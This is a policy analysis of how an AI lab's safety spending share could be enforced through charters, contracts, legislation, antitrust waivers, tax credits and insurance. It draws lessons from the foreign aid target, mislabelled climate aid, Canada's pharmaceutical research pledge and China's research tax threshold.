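A lab could write its safety spending target into its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to own at least 2 percent of the company. Those shareholders would be suing to make their own investment less profitable. They could also vote with the board to amend the charter.

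A contract needs another party who wants the lab to keep its side of the deal. Suppose a lab agrees to supply a university with 1,000 chips for three years in return for research. If the lab stops after one year, the university will notice at once, so *p* is close to 1, and it can sue for roughly what it would cost to rent the missing chips elsewhere. A bare promise to donate the chips would be much harder to enforce, because the university would have given nothing in return.

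Handing over the chips in advance is a stronger commitment still. The AI Futures Project's plan would let companies meet their safety floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits, and a product team can't take back chips that the lab no longer controls. But a lab can't hand over compute it hasn't bought yet, so it would have to keep making new transfers, perhaps every quarter. It could stop at any point, but with quarterly transfers it could hide the breach for three months at most.

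Outside researchers also may not have access to the lab's newest models, which some safety research requires. If the lab gives them access, more people could leak or steal the models. A lab might reasonably split its share, keeping the work that needs unreleased models in-house and giving outside researchers compute for the rest.

### The bills of 2026 and the EU's AI Act

A law could require every large lab to spend a minimum share on safety. Labs could not then waive the rule when it became expensive, and the government would write the definitions. None of the main American proposals does this.

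*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. As the paper describes them, none requires a lab to devote a fixed share of its money or compute to safety.

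**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest would also need an outside organisation to judge whether they had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk. Like a risk ceiling, the Act would set no minimum for safety spending.

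The bill would still make labs calculate some of the figures a spending target needs. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its strictest rules to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over 36 months. The spending total includes affiliated companies, so a lab couldn't avoid the rules by moving costs to a subsidiary. But it combines spending on security and evaluation with spending on training. Congress could use the total as the denominator for a safety share, but would still have to define which spending counts as safety.

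The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification.

**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require labs to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so the agency could probably use this power to cap capability research, but the power to limit inputs would not let it require labs to spend money on safety.

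In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the proposed bill is designed so that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then a lab that triples its compute every year would have about five times as much.

Earlier in 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main requirements for frontier models as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

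The EU's AI Act doesn't set a share either. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Labs that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also agree to give the staff who manage these risks adequate resources, including computing power, but the code sets no minimum.

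The table applies the penalties in these laws to the lab that gains $1 billion by falling short. It assumes that the lab has $20 billion in revenue, that the law covers its promised share, and that the shortfall counts as one violation lasting a year.

| Law | Who could enforce it | Maximum fine | Cost to this lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
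| FRONTIER Act, July version | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | $600 million |

Each of these fines would be smaller than the lab's gain, even if the lab were certain to get caught. Regulators have other powers. For example, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the government could issue such an order only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a missed spending target wouldn't show that it did.

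A statutory floor would work better with a fine tied to the shortfall. If a lab had to pay three times its shortfall, the $1 billion shortfall in this example would bring a $3 billion fine, enough to deter the lab if the chance of detection were above one in three. The fine would also grow with the lab. Detection may become easier, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

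A legislature can also change its mind, as Britain's did over its legal target for foreign aid. International meetings on AI shifted their focus from safety in 2023 to sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Still, repealing a law requires a public vote, so it is harder than abandoning a pledge, which a lab can do in a budget meeting.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

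Labs might find it easier to keep to a share if they all promised it together, because none would fall behind the others. But American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to offer less is a classic example. If two labs each moved 20 units of compute from customers to safety, their customers would have 40 fewer units to use and would probably pay more.

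Good intentions are not much of a defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. A signed pledge that included a percentage would be stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements are.

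Damages could be large because people who win a private antitrust case can collect three times their loss. If an agreement raised the price of a subscription by $2 a month for 10 million people, those subscribers would lose $240 million in a year and could recover $720 million. A lab could therefore lose more money by keeping a joint pledge than by breaking it.

Dario Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs talk about safety. The request is reasonable because a lab's lawyers may advise it not to discuss its safety share with rivals, even though each lab would spend more if it knew the others were doing the same.

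Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. That is true of work a lab can do alone, but a joint commitment requires agreement with other labs. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A loosely written exemption could let the largest labs serve fewer customers at higher prices and justify it as a safety measure.

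Guidance would probably be enough for labs to share test results or agree on how to define safety compute. It would give much less protection to an agreement on a minimum share, since courts and private plaintiffs don't have to follow it. A minimum set by law would avoid most of this problem, because each lab would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. American law also generally allows rivals to lobby together for such a rule.

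### Fines and subsidies

Governments could instead make safety more profitable and leave labs to choose how much to spend. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. The AI company first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

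Each firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. The firm would pay *a* even with a perfectly trained model. If it buys safety data at a price of λ per example, its most profitable total amount of data is proportional to (*b*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

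When β is 1, this is the square root of *b*/λ, so firms would use about 41 percent more safety data if a fine doubled the cost of accidents or a subsidy halved the price of the data. The fine costs taxpayers nothing but lowers profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly. The subsidy raises profits but needs public money.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can win business from its rivals. The AI company may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the AI company out of the market.

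These results apply to everyday failures such as toxic answers or bad legal advice. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, the main concern of people who want a safety share.

### A tax credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with exceptions for sensitive material) and maintain a public policy for managing risks as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years. The proposal assumes that commercial pressure leads labs to neglect safety, citing OpenAI's disbanded team as an example. It doesn't estimate how much extra research the credit would produce.

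Cutting the price of safety work by a quarter would increase the amount firms buy by about 15 percent, according to a rough estimate from Tsoy's formula with β equal to 1. That would raise a lab's safety work from 6 percent of its research compute to about 7 percent, if everything else stayed the same.

The condition that safety spending must rise is meant to limit the credit to spending that would not have happened otherwise, but a growing company can meet it too easily. Suppose a lab's research budget triples from $1 billion to $3 billion while safety's share falls from 6 percent to 3 percent. Safety spending still rises from $60 million to $90 million, so the lab qualifies. The lab receives $7.5 million if the credit covers only the increase, or $22.5 million if the credit covers all safety spending.

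A tax credit that covers only the increase in a lab's safety spending saves public money, but an extra dollar spent this year also raises next year's baseline by a dollar. The lab earns 25 cents of credit now and can lose 25 cents next year. Setting the baseline as a share of total research spending would avoid both this loss and the expense of crediting all safety spending, though the tax authority would then have to measure the share.

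The list of qualifying research is also broad. It includes data privacy, bias and human-AI collaboration, and a lab could probably relabel a lot of ordinary product work as human-AI collaboration. And a tax credit is worth little to a company that makes no profit, unless the government pays it out in cash.

### Compulsory insurance

Fines and lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would turn down a $200 million precaution that removed the risk entirely.

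Insurance could change that decision. If the law required $300 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $300 million a year to break even. The lab would save money by buying the precaution if the insurer could verify it and lowered the premium. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses economic theory and cases from other industries to examine when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout concludes that insurers are most useful against catastrophic accidents that mainly hurt people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent these. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it, and they sometimes pay for safety research.

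Trout recommends requiring only a few major frontier AI developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A lab could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. A joint insurer would have a reason to fund research that any one lab would neglect, because a method that made every lab safer would reduce the insurer's expected claims from all of them.

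Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, acknowledges that insurers have often failed as regulators. Some have set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged box-ticking. A frontier AI insurer would also have to price disasters that have never happened, which is the same measurement problem that makes a ceiling on risk hard to enforce. No insurer could pay claims after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so even a well-priced premium would reflect only the disasters that leave someone to compensate.

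## The foreign aid target and what counts as aid

Rich countries have had a spending target for foreign aid and a shared definition of aid for more than fifty years, so their record is a good test of whether an agreed definition prevents relabelling. The United Nations adopted the target of 0.7 percent of national income in 1970, and only four of the main donor countries exceeded it in 2025. The definition lets donors count money they spend at home, but it also makes that spending easy to find.

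### Where 0.7 percent came from

The World Council of Churches made the earliest proposal in the 1950s, for 1 percent of national income, including private investment. According to *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*, a short history from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), this had the same flaw as the EU's research target, because governments could not control private investment. The economist Jan Tinbergen estimated how much money poor countries needed from abroad to grow at a desirable rate, and his work led to a proposed target of 0.75 percent for governments alone. In 1969 an international commission suggested 0.7 percent, and the UN General Assembly adopted that figure in 1970.

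The resolution asked rich countries only for their "best efforts" to reach the target by the middle of the decade, as Development Initiatives notes. The United States refused to commit to any specific figure.

The 0.7 percent target, unlike the one-third share proposed for AI, began with an economic calculation, but that calculation is out of date. Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), explains in *Management of the official development assistance spending target* that developing countries now save far more than they did in the 1960s, and that most of them receive much more private capital than aid. Governments kept the number anyway, as a benchmark for generosity.

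Most donors have never come close to the aid target. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) estimates aid from the main donors at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their combined income. Norway gave 1.03 percent, Luxembourg 0.99, Sweden 0.85 and Denmark 0.72. After inflation, total aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of the drop.

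### Who decides what counts

The donors themselves decide what counts as aid, through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee. The committee introduced the term "official development assistance" in 1969 but did not fully define it until 1972, according to *The accidental birth of official development assistance*, an OECD paper. The UN set its aid target in 1970, two years before the definition was complete.

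Under the current definition, spending has to pass four tests:

- A government or official agency provides it.
- It goes to a country on the committee's list, or through an approved international organisation.
- Its main purpose is the economic development and welfare of developing countries.
- If it is a loan, the terms are easier than the market would offer.

The third test depends on what the donor intended, not on the result. An irrigation scheme that fails still counts in full. A port that lifts thousands of people out of poverty doesn't count if the donor built it mainly to win contracts for its own companies.

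### The disputed items

The table shows how much four disputed rules contributed to the 2025 total. The first three amounts are spending that donors counted as aid, and the last is how much a change in accounting method altered the total.

| Item | Amount | Share of all aid | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees in the donor country | $23.0 billion | 13.2% | The money stays at home |
| Debt relief | $361 million | 0.2% | The borrower may never have been able to repay |
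| Support for private companies | $4.6 billion | 2.6% | Private investors might have paid anyway |
| New way of counting loans | $2.8 billion | 1.6% | The result depends on the discount rate |

**Refugee costs** are the largest item. Since 1988 donors have been able to count some of what they spend on housing, feeding and schooling refugees during their first year in the country. The committee reasoned that this is humanitarian help wherever it takes place. That is a more serious argument than Italy's for counting a bridge as defence, but the rule lets a donor move towards the target without sending anything abroad. Germany has reached 0.7 percent only in years when refugee costs jumped. Sweden limits the refugee costs it counts to 8 percent of its aid budget, although the rules would let it count more.

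**Debt relief** is now a very small part of aid. Counting it is controversial because forgiving a loan costs the lender little if the borrower was never going to repay, and gives the borrower no new money to spend.

Since the 2018 figures, donors have counted only the "gift portion" of a loan as aid. This is the amount lent minus the present value of all future repayments. Previously, they counted the whole loan when they paid it out and subtracted the principal as the borrower repaid it.

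Suppose a donor lends $100 million and gets back $110 million after ten years. Under the old method, the donor would count $100 million of aid now and subtract $100 million in year ten. Under the new method, with a discount rate of 5 percent, the repayment is worth $67.5 million today, so the donor counts $32.5 million now and subtracts nothing later. The donor would count $53.5 million at a discount rate of 9 percent and about $18 million at 3 percent.

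The new method measures generosity better because it distinguishes a cheap loan from a gift. But a donor that can borrow at 3 percent gets too much credit if the rules use a higher rate, and the committee of donors chooses the rates. In 2025 the new method raised the donors' total by only 1.6 percent, but it raised Japan's measured aid by 19.9 percent and cut Canada's by 28.5 percent, and changes that large can alter how donors rank.

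**Support for private companies** includes loans, share purchases and guarantees. Its value as aid depends on additionality, meaning whether the investment would have happened without it. For example, a commercial bank might have financed a factory that aid paid for. ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026) found that British International Investment, the state-owned body that makes many of Britain's investments, still favours larger middle-income markets over the poorest countries.

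The disputed categories of refugee costs, debt relief and support for companies accounted for 16 percent of reported aid in 2025. Without them, aid would fall to about 0.22 percent of the donors' income. Excluding them entirely is a harsh way to count, since much of this spending does help people in need.

### A rising total with less money abroad

Britain's aid in 2022 shows how much a disputed item can matter to one donor. The first two rows of the table come from the final figures in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statistics on International Development*. The last row is the difference between them.

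| UK aid | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £11,423 million | £12,786 million | +£1,363 million |
| Refugees in the UK | £1,052 million | £3,690 million | +£2,638 million |
| Everything else | £10,371 million | £9,096 million | −£1,275 million |

Britain's total aid rose by 12 percent, but aid excluding refugee costs fell by 12 percent. According to Bond (2023), a network of British development charities, African countries received £486 million less than the year before, and spending on water and sanitation fell by 41 percent. Britain officially gave 0.51 percent of its income in aid, or 0.36 percent without refugee costs.

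The money did pay for people's housing, often in hotels, which cost £6.8 million a day by October 2022. But Britain treated its aid target as a maximum as well as a minimum, so extra spending on hotels mostly came from the budget for programmes abroad. The Treasury offset part of this with an additional £2.5 billion over two years.

ICAI found that unlimited access to the aid budget also gave the Home Office less reason to find cheaper housing. In 2023 Britain reported three times as much aid spending per asylum seeker as France, Germany and Sweden. The accounting rule did more than relabel spending, because it made an expensive policy cheaper for the department running it.

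A lab that counted its safeguard classifiers towards a fixed safety share could end up in the same position. Suppose it reserves 20 units of compute for safety, 4 for classifiers and 16 for research. If misuse rises and the classifiers need 10 units, research falls to 10, even though the lab still reports using 20 units for safety.

### Checking the climate label

Donors also label their aid by purpose, and independent researchers have checked some of those labels. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. Most base their reports on "Rio markers", codes that show whether climate is a project's main aim, a significant aim or not an aim. Donors assign the codes themselves, and nobody systematically checks them.

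*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010) examined 636,962 projects that 21 donors had funded between 1995 and 2008. The donors had marked 10,414 of them as climate-related. Keyword searches and a manual reading of some descriptions showed that only 4,321 of these clearly were, while 3,226, almost a third, clearly were not. The rest had descriptions too thin to judge. Belgium had marked a festival of love films and a project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo as climate-related.

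Some of this was carelessness. Donors had also failed to mark 12,238 projects that were related to climate, although many of those helped countries adapt to climate change, which the marker did not officially cover at the time. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that the coding also depended on politics, which carelessness alone should not produce. They linked the misreporting to aid agencies' wish to benefit from public support for climate policy. The final version of their analysis, published in 2011, covers 1995 to 2007.

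The OECD replied that keywords miss relevant projects, that officials may know more about a project than its short public description contains, and that the markers were voluntary in most of those years. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) dealt with the first and third objections in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*. They chose 2012, when the markers were part of standard reporting, and read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as helping countries adapt to climate change.

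They found no explicit adaptation aim in 3,444 projects, or 66 percent, and could not classify another 439. They could confirm only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had claimed as adaptation aid. Eight of the ten most expensive projects had a higher score than their descriptions justified. Weikmans and colleagues summarise earlier recodings with similar results. About 70 percent of the marked projects in one sample, and 65 percent of 6,107 adaptation projects from 2010, did not deserve their label.

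These studies can't prove that the unconfirmed money did nothing for the climate. An engineer might have designed a road to survive floods without anyone mentioning it in the database, and Weikmans and colleagues had the resources to code each project only once. But the rules require a project's documents to state the adaptation aim explicitly, so the fairest conclusion is that donors failed to justify more than three quarters of the money they claimed.

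The markers also overstate the amounts. If a $100 million road includes $5 million of flood drains, the donor can mark adaptation as a significant aim, and the database applies that label to the full $100 million. Most countries scale down the amounts for such projects before reporting them to the UN, but their scaling factors range from 0 to 100 percent, so the same road could count as anything from $0 to $100 million depending on the country.

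Researchers could do this checking only because donors publish a description of every project. Dean and Larsen propose that labs describe about 30 randomly chosen projects, which would allow a smaller version of the same check. If a lab had mislabelled a third of its projects, about ten of the 30 would have the wrong label, enough for an outsider to notice if the descriptions were good.

### Spending to a deadline

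Britain promised in 2010 to spend 0.7 percent of its national income on aid from 2013 onwards, and it tried to hit that figure to two decimal places. This left a margin of roughly £100 million either way. The Department for International Development, then the aid ministry, had until December 31 each year to make up any gap left by other departments, and it had to do this before it knew that year's national income.

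As a result, the ministry rushed to spend late in the year. The National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2015) found that the ministry spent 40 percent of its 2013 aid in November and December, when an even pace would have been 17 percent. In May it had realised that its plans would fall short and that it might have to spend up to 10 percent more. It could add only activities that would pay out before the end of the year, so it may have passed over better ones. Between 2011 and 2013 it had too few approved or designed projects to use its whole budget.

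The ministry also used promissory notes, which are binding commitments to pay international bodies later. Under the accounting rules, these counted as aid when they were issued, even though the recipients typically cashed them about two years afterwards. The need to raise that year's aid affected the size of the notes the ministry issued in December. At the start of that month, forecasts suggested that Britain might now overshoot the target, so the ministry arranged to delay a £50 million payment until January.

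Two years after that report, the ministry was spreading its spending more evenly, but other departments had begun to rush theirs. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017), five of the 11 bodies it examined spent over half of their 2016 budget in the last three months of the year. The value of uncashed promissory notes had risen from £4.3 billion in March 2014 to £8.7 billion at the end of 2016. The Treasury had also asked departments to look through their existing spending for anything that might qualify as aid, which comes close to asking them to relabel it.

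None of this proves that Britain wasted the money. The auditors did not judge the value of individual projects. Devex's *No smoking gun* compares hitting the target to landing a jumbo jet on an aircraft carrier in rough seas. In 2020, ICAI's *Management of the 0.7% ODA spending target* found that the system had improved and that shifting payments to international bodies from one calendar year to another had done no harm. The review did not come across any wrongly classified aid, although ICAI had earlier raised concerns about a research fund.

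Much of the trouble came from demanding an exact result every calendar year. Denmark meets its commitment as an average over several years, and ICAI recommended that Britain consider a three-year average. An average would help a lab too, since under a strict annual target it might run whatever large safety experiment was ready in December to meet it. The averaging period would have to be short, though, because safety work is worth less the later it comes.

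### A law that ministers could break

UK Parliament's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* (2015) legally requires the government to meet the target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid every year. If it misses the target, a minister must give Parliament a statement explaining why and describing any steps towards meeting it the following year. Under section 3, this statement is the "only means of securing accountability", and a breach does not make anything the government has done unlawful.

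Fox (2025), in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, recounts that a parliamentary committee warned in 2010 that a nearly identical draft bill would give ministers "an easy excuse" for missing the target. When the later bill reached committee stage in the House of Commons, MPs spent five minutes on its accountability clauses. Supporters expected governments to meet the target to avoid embarrassment.

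Embarrassment was not enough to keep the government to the target. In November 2020, after the pandemic had shrunk the economy, it announced a temporary cut in aid to 0.5 percent. Ministers first suggested that they would change the law, then decided that they didn't need to. In July 2021 the Commons approved two conditions for returning to 0.7 percent: the government would have to stop borrowing for day-to-day spending, and its debt would have to be falling relative to the economy. The vote was 333 to 298 and had no legal force. A charity that had lost its funding went to the High Court, which refused to let the case proceed.

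In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer deepened the temporary cut, announcing that aid would fall to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for higher defence spending. Britain thus moved further from the international aid target as it raised spending towards the defence one. Aid in 2025 was £13.04 billion, or 0.43 percent of national income, and 0.35 percent without refugee costs, according to Bond's *Statistics paint a bleak picture for the world’s most marginalised* (2026).

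Part of that drop came from a much less noticed change, which meant that from 2025 the foreign ministry no longer had to top up the total when other departments spent less than expected. As a result, the year's cuts came to at least £1.2 billion, according to Bond's *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026). ICAI expects British aid to be 42 percent below its 2023 peak by 2027–28, with between £1.5 billion and £2.2 billion a year still spent on refugees in Britain.

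The 0.7 percent duty is still law, but its history is a warning about any AI rule that would let a lab miss its safety share as long as it published an explanation. The Act lists acceptable reasons for missing the target, including the state of the economy and the public finances, and a lab could just as easily cite competition or a shortage of chips.

### What the target achieved

Britain also provides the best evidence that the target worked for a while. It raised its aid from 0.47 percent of national income in 2005 to 0.7 percent in 2013 and kept it there until 2020. The aid ministry's budget grew by a third in 2013–14, the financial year the promise fell due, while the government was cutting most other departments. That timing is hard to explain without the target, so it is much clearer here than in most cases that the target led to extra spending. Luxembourg did something similar on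 a smaller scale. Luxembourg Development Cooperation's *Trends in official development assistance* records that the country's prime minister announced in 1992 that it wanted to give 0.7 percent by 2000, and it did.

The case is weaker for Sweden, Norway and Denmark, which all reached 0.7 percent in the 1970s and have mostly stayed above it since. Their voters may simply like foreign aid, but a shared number probably helped those voters notice when a government fell behind. In 2025, when 26 of 34 donors cut their aid, all four countries above the target increased theirs. None of the four has a law that requires 0.7 percent. Belgium has one, but ICAI reported in 2020 that Belgium had never met the target and instead explained why to its parliament each year.

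Critics of the target, such as the economist Michael Clemens in Devex's *Donors unlikely to meet 0.7 percent aid target*, reply that once politicians focus on spending, impact comes "a very distant second". In 2013 the ministry was short of projects ready to start, even though, as British officials told ICAI, the world has far more worthwhile projects than aid can pay for.

The common definition has held up better than the target. Because donors report refugee costs separately, anyone can subtract them and see that British aid to the rest of the world fell in 2022. AI labs have no common definition of safety compute. If they set up a committee to write one, they would have the same reason as aid donors to make the rules generous. Even so, outsiders would learn more from generous rules that every lab followed, with each disputed item reported on its own line, than from a private definition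 at each lab.

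## Spending quotas on companies

Governments have also set spending targets for companies. These are closer to an AI lab's situation than foreign aid targets are, because a company gives up profit to comply. Canadian drug makers met a research target for about eight years, then let their spending fall to less than half the target. In China, about a quarter of the research spending that companies reported was other spending they had relabeled. Some Indian companies that had spent generously on social causes cut that spending after a law set a minimum. American health insurers met their quota by paying out more in claims instead of lowering premiums.

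### Canada's drug makers and the 10 percent pledge

Before 1987, a Canadian generic drug maker could get a licence to copy a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent, usually for a royalty of 4 percent of its sales of the copy. Parliament then passed Bill C-22, which kept such copies off the market for a drug's first seven years, or ten if the copy used imported ingredients. In response, the association of brand-name drug makers promised that its members would do more research in Canada.

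The companies promised to raise research and development spending from 4.9 percent of their sales to 8 percent by the end of 1991 and 10 percent by the end of 1996, according to *R&D Expenditures in Canada and Other Countries*, a draft government paper by Duncan and Blaker (1991). Lee, Mahl and colleagues describe the promise as "legally unenforceable" in *Multinational Pharmaceutical Companies Shortchange Canada in Research and Development Investments*.

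Bill C-22 also created a regulator, the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board (PMPRB), which publishes the industry's research spending every year. The table's figures come from the PMPRB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and cover every company that sells patented medicines in Canada, including some outside the association.

| Year | Research spending, share of sales |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 6.1% |
| 1993 | 10.6% |
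| 1995 | 11.7% |
| 2000 | 10.1% |
| 2001 | 9.9% |
| 2010 | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 4.1% |

At first the companies did better than they had promised. The association's members reached 9.2 percent in 1990, a year before they were due to reach 8 percent. By 1995 they were at 12.5 percent, according to an assessment by the audit firm Ernst & Young in Industry Canada and Health Canada's *Review of the Patent Act Amendment Act, 1992 (Bill C-91)* (1997).

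It is less clear that the pledge caused the rise. Duncan and Blaker calculate that between 1988 and 1990 the companies spent $265.9 million more than they would have at the old rate of 4.9 percent (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars). But drug companies were putting more of their revenue into research in many countries at the time, and some commentators suspected that Canada would have received its share of that growth anyway.

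Between 2001 and 2022, research spending in Canada fell from 9.9 to 3.1 percent of sales, while in eleven comparison countries, mostly European, it stayed close to 20 percent. The PMPRB warns that the foreign figures come from a trade association and may use a different definition of research, so the levels aren't comparable. The trends are more informative, and they suggest that Canada's decline was not part of a worldwide one.

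The government had lost most of its leverage by then. In 1993 a second law, Bill C-91, abolished the licences. The association's president wrote to the industry minister that members would keep to 10 percent "for as long as Bill C-91 stays in effect". Parliament had to review the law after four years. The ratio stayed above 11 percent through 1998, shortly after that review began, then fell in most years until 2022. By the time it dropped below 10 percent, Canada could not easily bring the licences back, because its trade agreements prohibited them in all but very limited circumstances.

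This timing doesn't prove that the companies were waiting for the review to pass. Drug companies also prefer to do research near their headquarters, which for many of these companies were abroad. But they had already received what they wanted in return for the pledge, and nobody could take it back if they broke the pledge.

The companies spent $624 million on research in 1995 and $1.29 billion in 2024, a small increase after inflation. Their sales grew about sixfold over the same period, so keeping to 10 percent of sales would have required about $3.2 billion in 2024. Lee and colleagues estimate that the association's members fell more than $7 billion short between 2010 and 2020.

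The members had also made the promise collectively, so no single company was responsible for spending 10 percent itself. Of the 101 companies for which the PMPRB could calculate a ratio in 2024, 46 reported no research, and five reported research worth more than half of their sales.

### A fight over the definition

The PMPRB still defines research by the tax rules of December 1987. These cover laboratory work and clinical trials up to the third phase, but not market research or routine testing. Innovative Medicines Canada, as the association is now called, says this definition is outdated. Using a broader one, it put the industry's ratio at 9.7 percent, almost three times the regulator's figure and close to the promised 10 percent.

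Lee and colleagues found that the $2.2 billion of research behind the association's claims was the top of Statistics Canada's range for the entire industry, including non-members. The range for members alone was $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. The broader definition also includes some research done outside Canada, which does little to fulfil a pledge to bring research to Canada. The narrower definition is more than 35 years old, though, and may well miss some modern research.

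Two other calculations for the members give much lower results than 9.7 percent. PMPRB's *Pharmaceutical research and development (R&D) investment and number of clinical trials* arrived at 5.8 percent with a broader measure and said that even this might be too high. More recently, Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Research and Development Pharmaceutical Sector, 2023* (2026) reported that members had $23.4 billion in revenue and spent $1.16 billion on in-house research, which works out to 5 percent, excluding research they paid others to do. The definition accounts for part of the gap, but the companies would probably miss the target under any reasonable definition.

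The denominator is open to dispute too. In a comment on the article by Lee and colleagues, a reader, Bill Dempster, pointed out that drug makers now pay insurance plans large rebates, which cut their prices by around 35 percent or more overall. If rebates reduced all of the industry's 2024 sales by 35 percent, its ratio would rise from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Dempster also noted that the 1993 letter had assumed no substantial change in business conditions or regulation. That condition is so broad that a company could use it as an excuse in almost any decade.

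### China's tax threshold

China used a tax cut rather than a promise to get companies to spend on research. Under a programme called InnoCom, companies that spent a large enough share of their sales on research paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. After a tax reform in 2008, the required share was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. Companies also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

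Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to find out how companies responded. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because crossing it changes the whole tax bill at once. Suppose a company has sales of 100 million yuan, needs to reach 4 percent, and currently spends 3 million yuan on research and makes a profit of 10 million. It has three options:

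- If it changes nothing, it pays 2.5 million in tax and keeps 7.5 million.
- If it spends another 1 million on research, its profit falls to 9 million, but the lower rate leaves it with 7.65 million. It comes out ahead even if the research is worthless.
- If it moves 1 million of office costs into its research accounts, its profit stays at 10 million and it keeps 8.5 million.

A company that starts at 1 percent of sales has much less reason to do real research. It would have to spend another 3 million to meet the quota, which would leave it with 5.95 million unless the research paid off. Relabelling 3 million of other costs instead would leave it with 8.5 million, although an inspector would be more likely to notice.

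**Bunching**, where unusually few companies are just below a threshold and unusually many are just above it, suggests that companies are responding to the threshold. Without a threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly as research spending rises from, say, 3 to 5 percent of sales. Researchers estimate this normal pattern from companies further away, whose spending the threshold is unlikely to affect, and compare it with the actual numbers near the threshold.

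For example, the normal pattern might imply 100 companies between 3.5 and 4 percent and 90 between 4 and 4.5 percent. If the tax records show 40 and 150, then about 60 companies seem to have moved up to get the tax cut. China's rules strengthen this inference because the threshold depends on a company's sales, and without the tax cut, small companies would be unlikely to favor spending 6 percent while large ones favored 3 percent.

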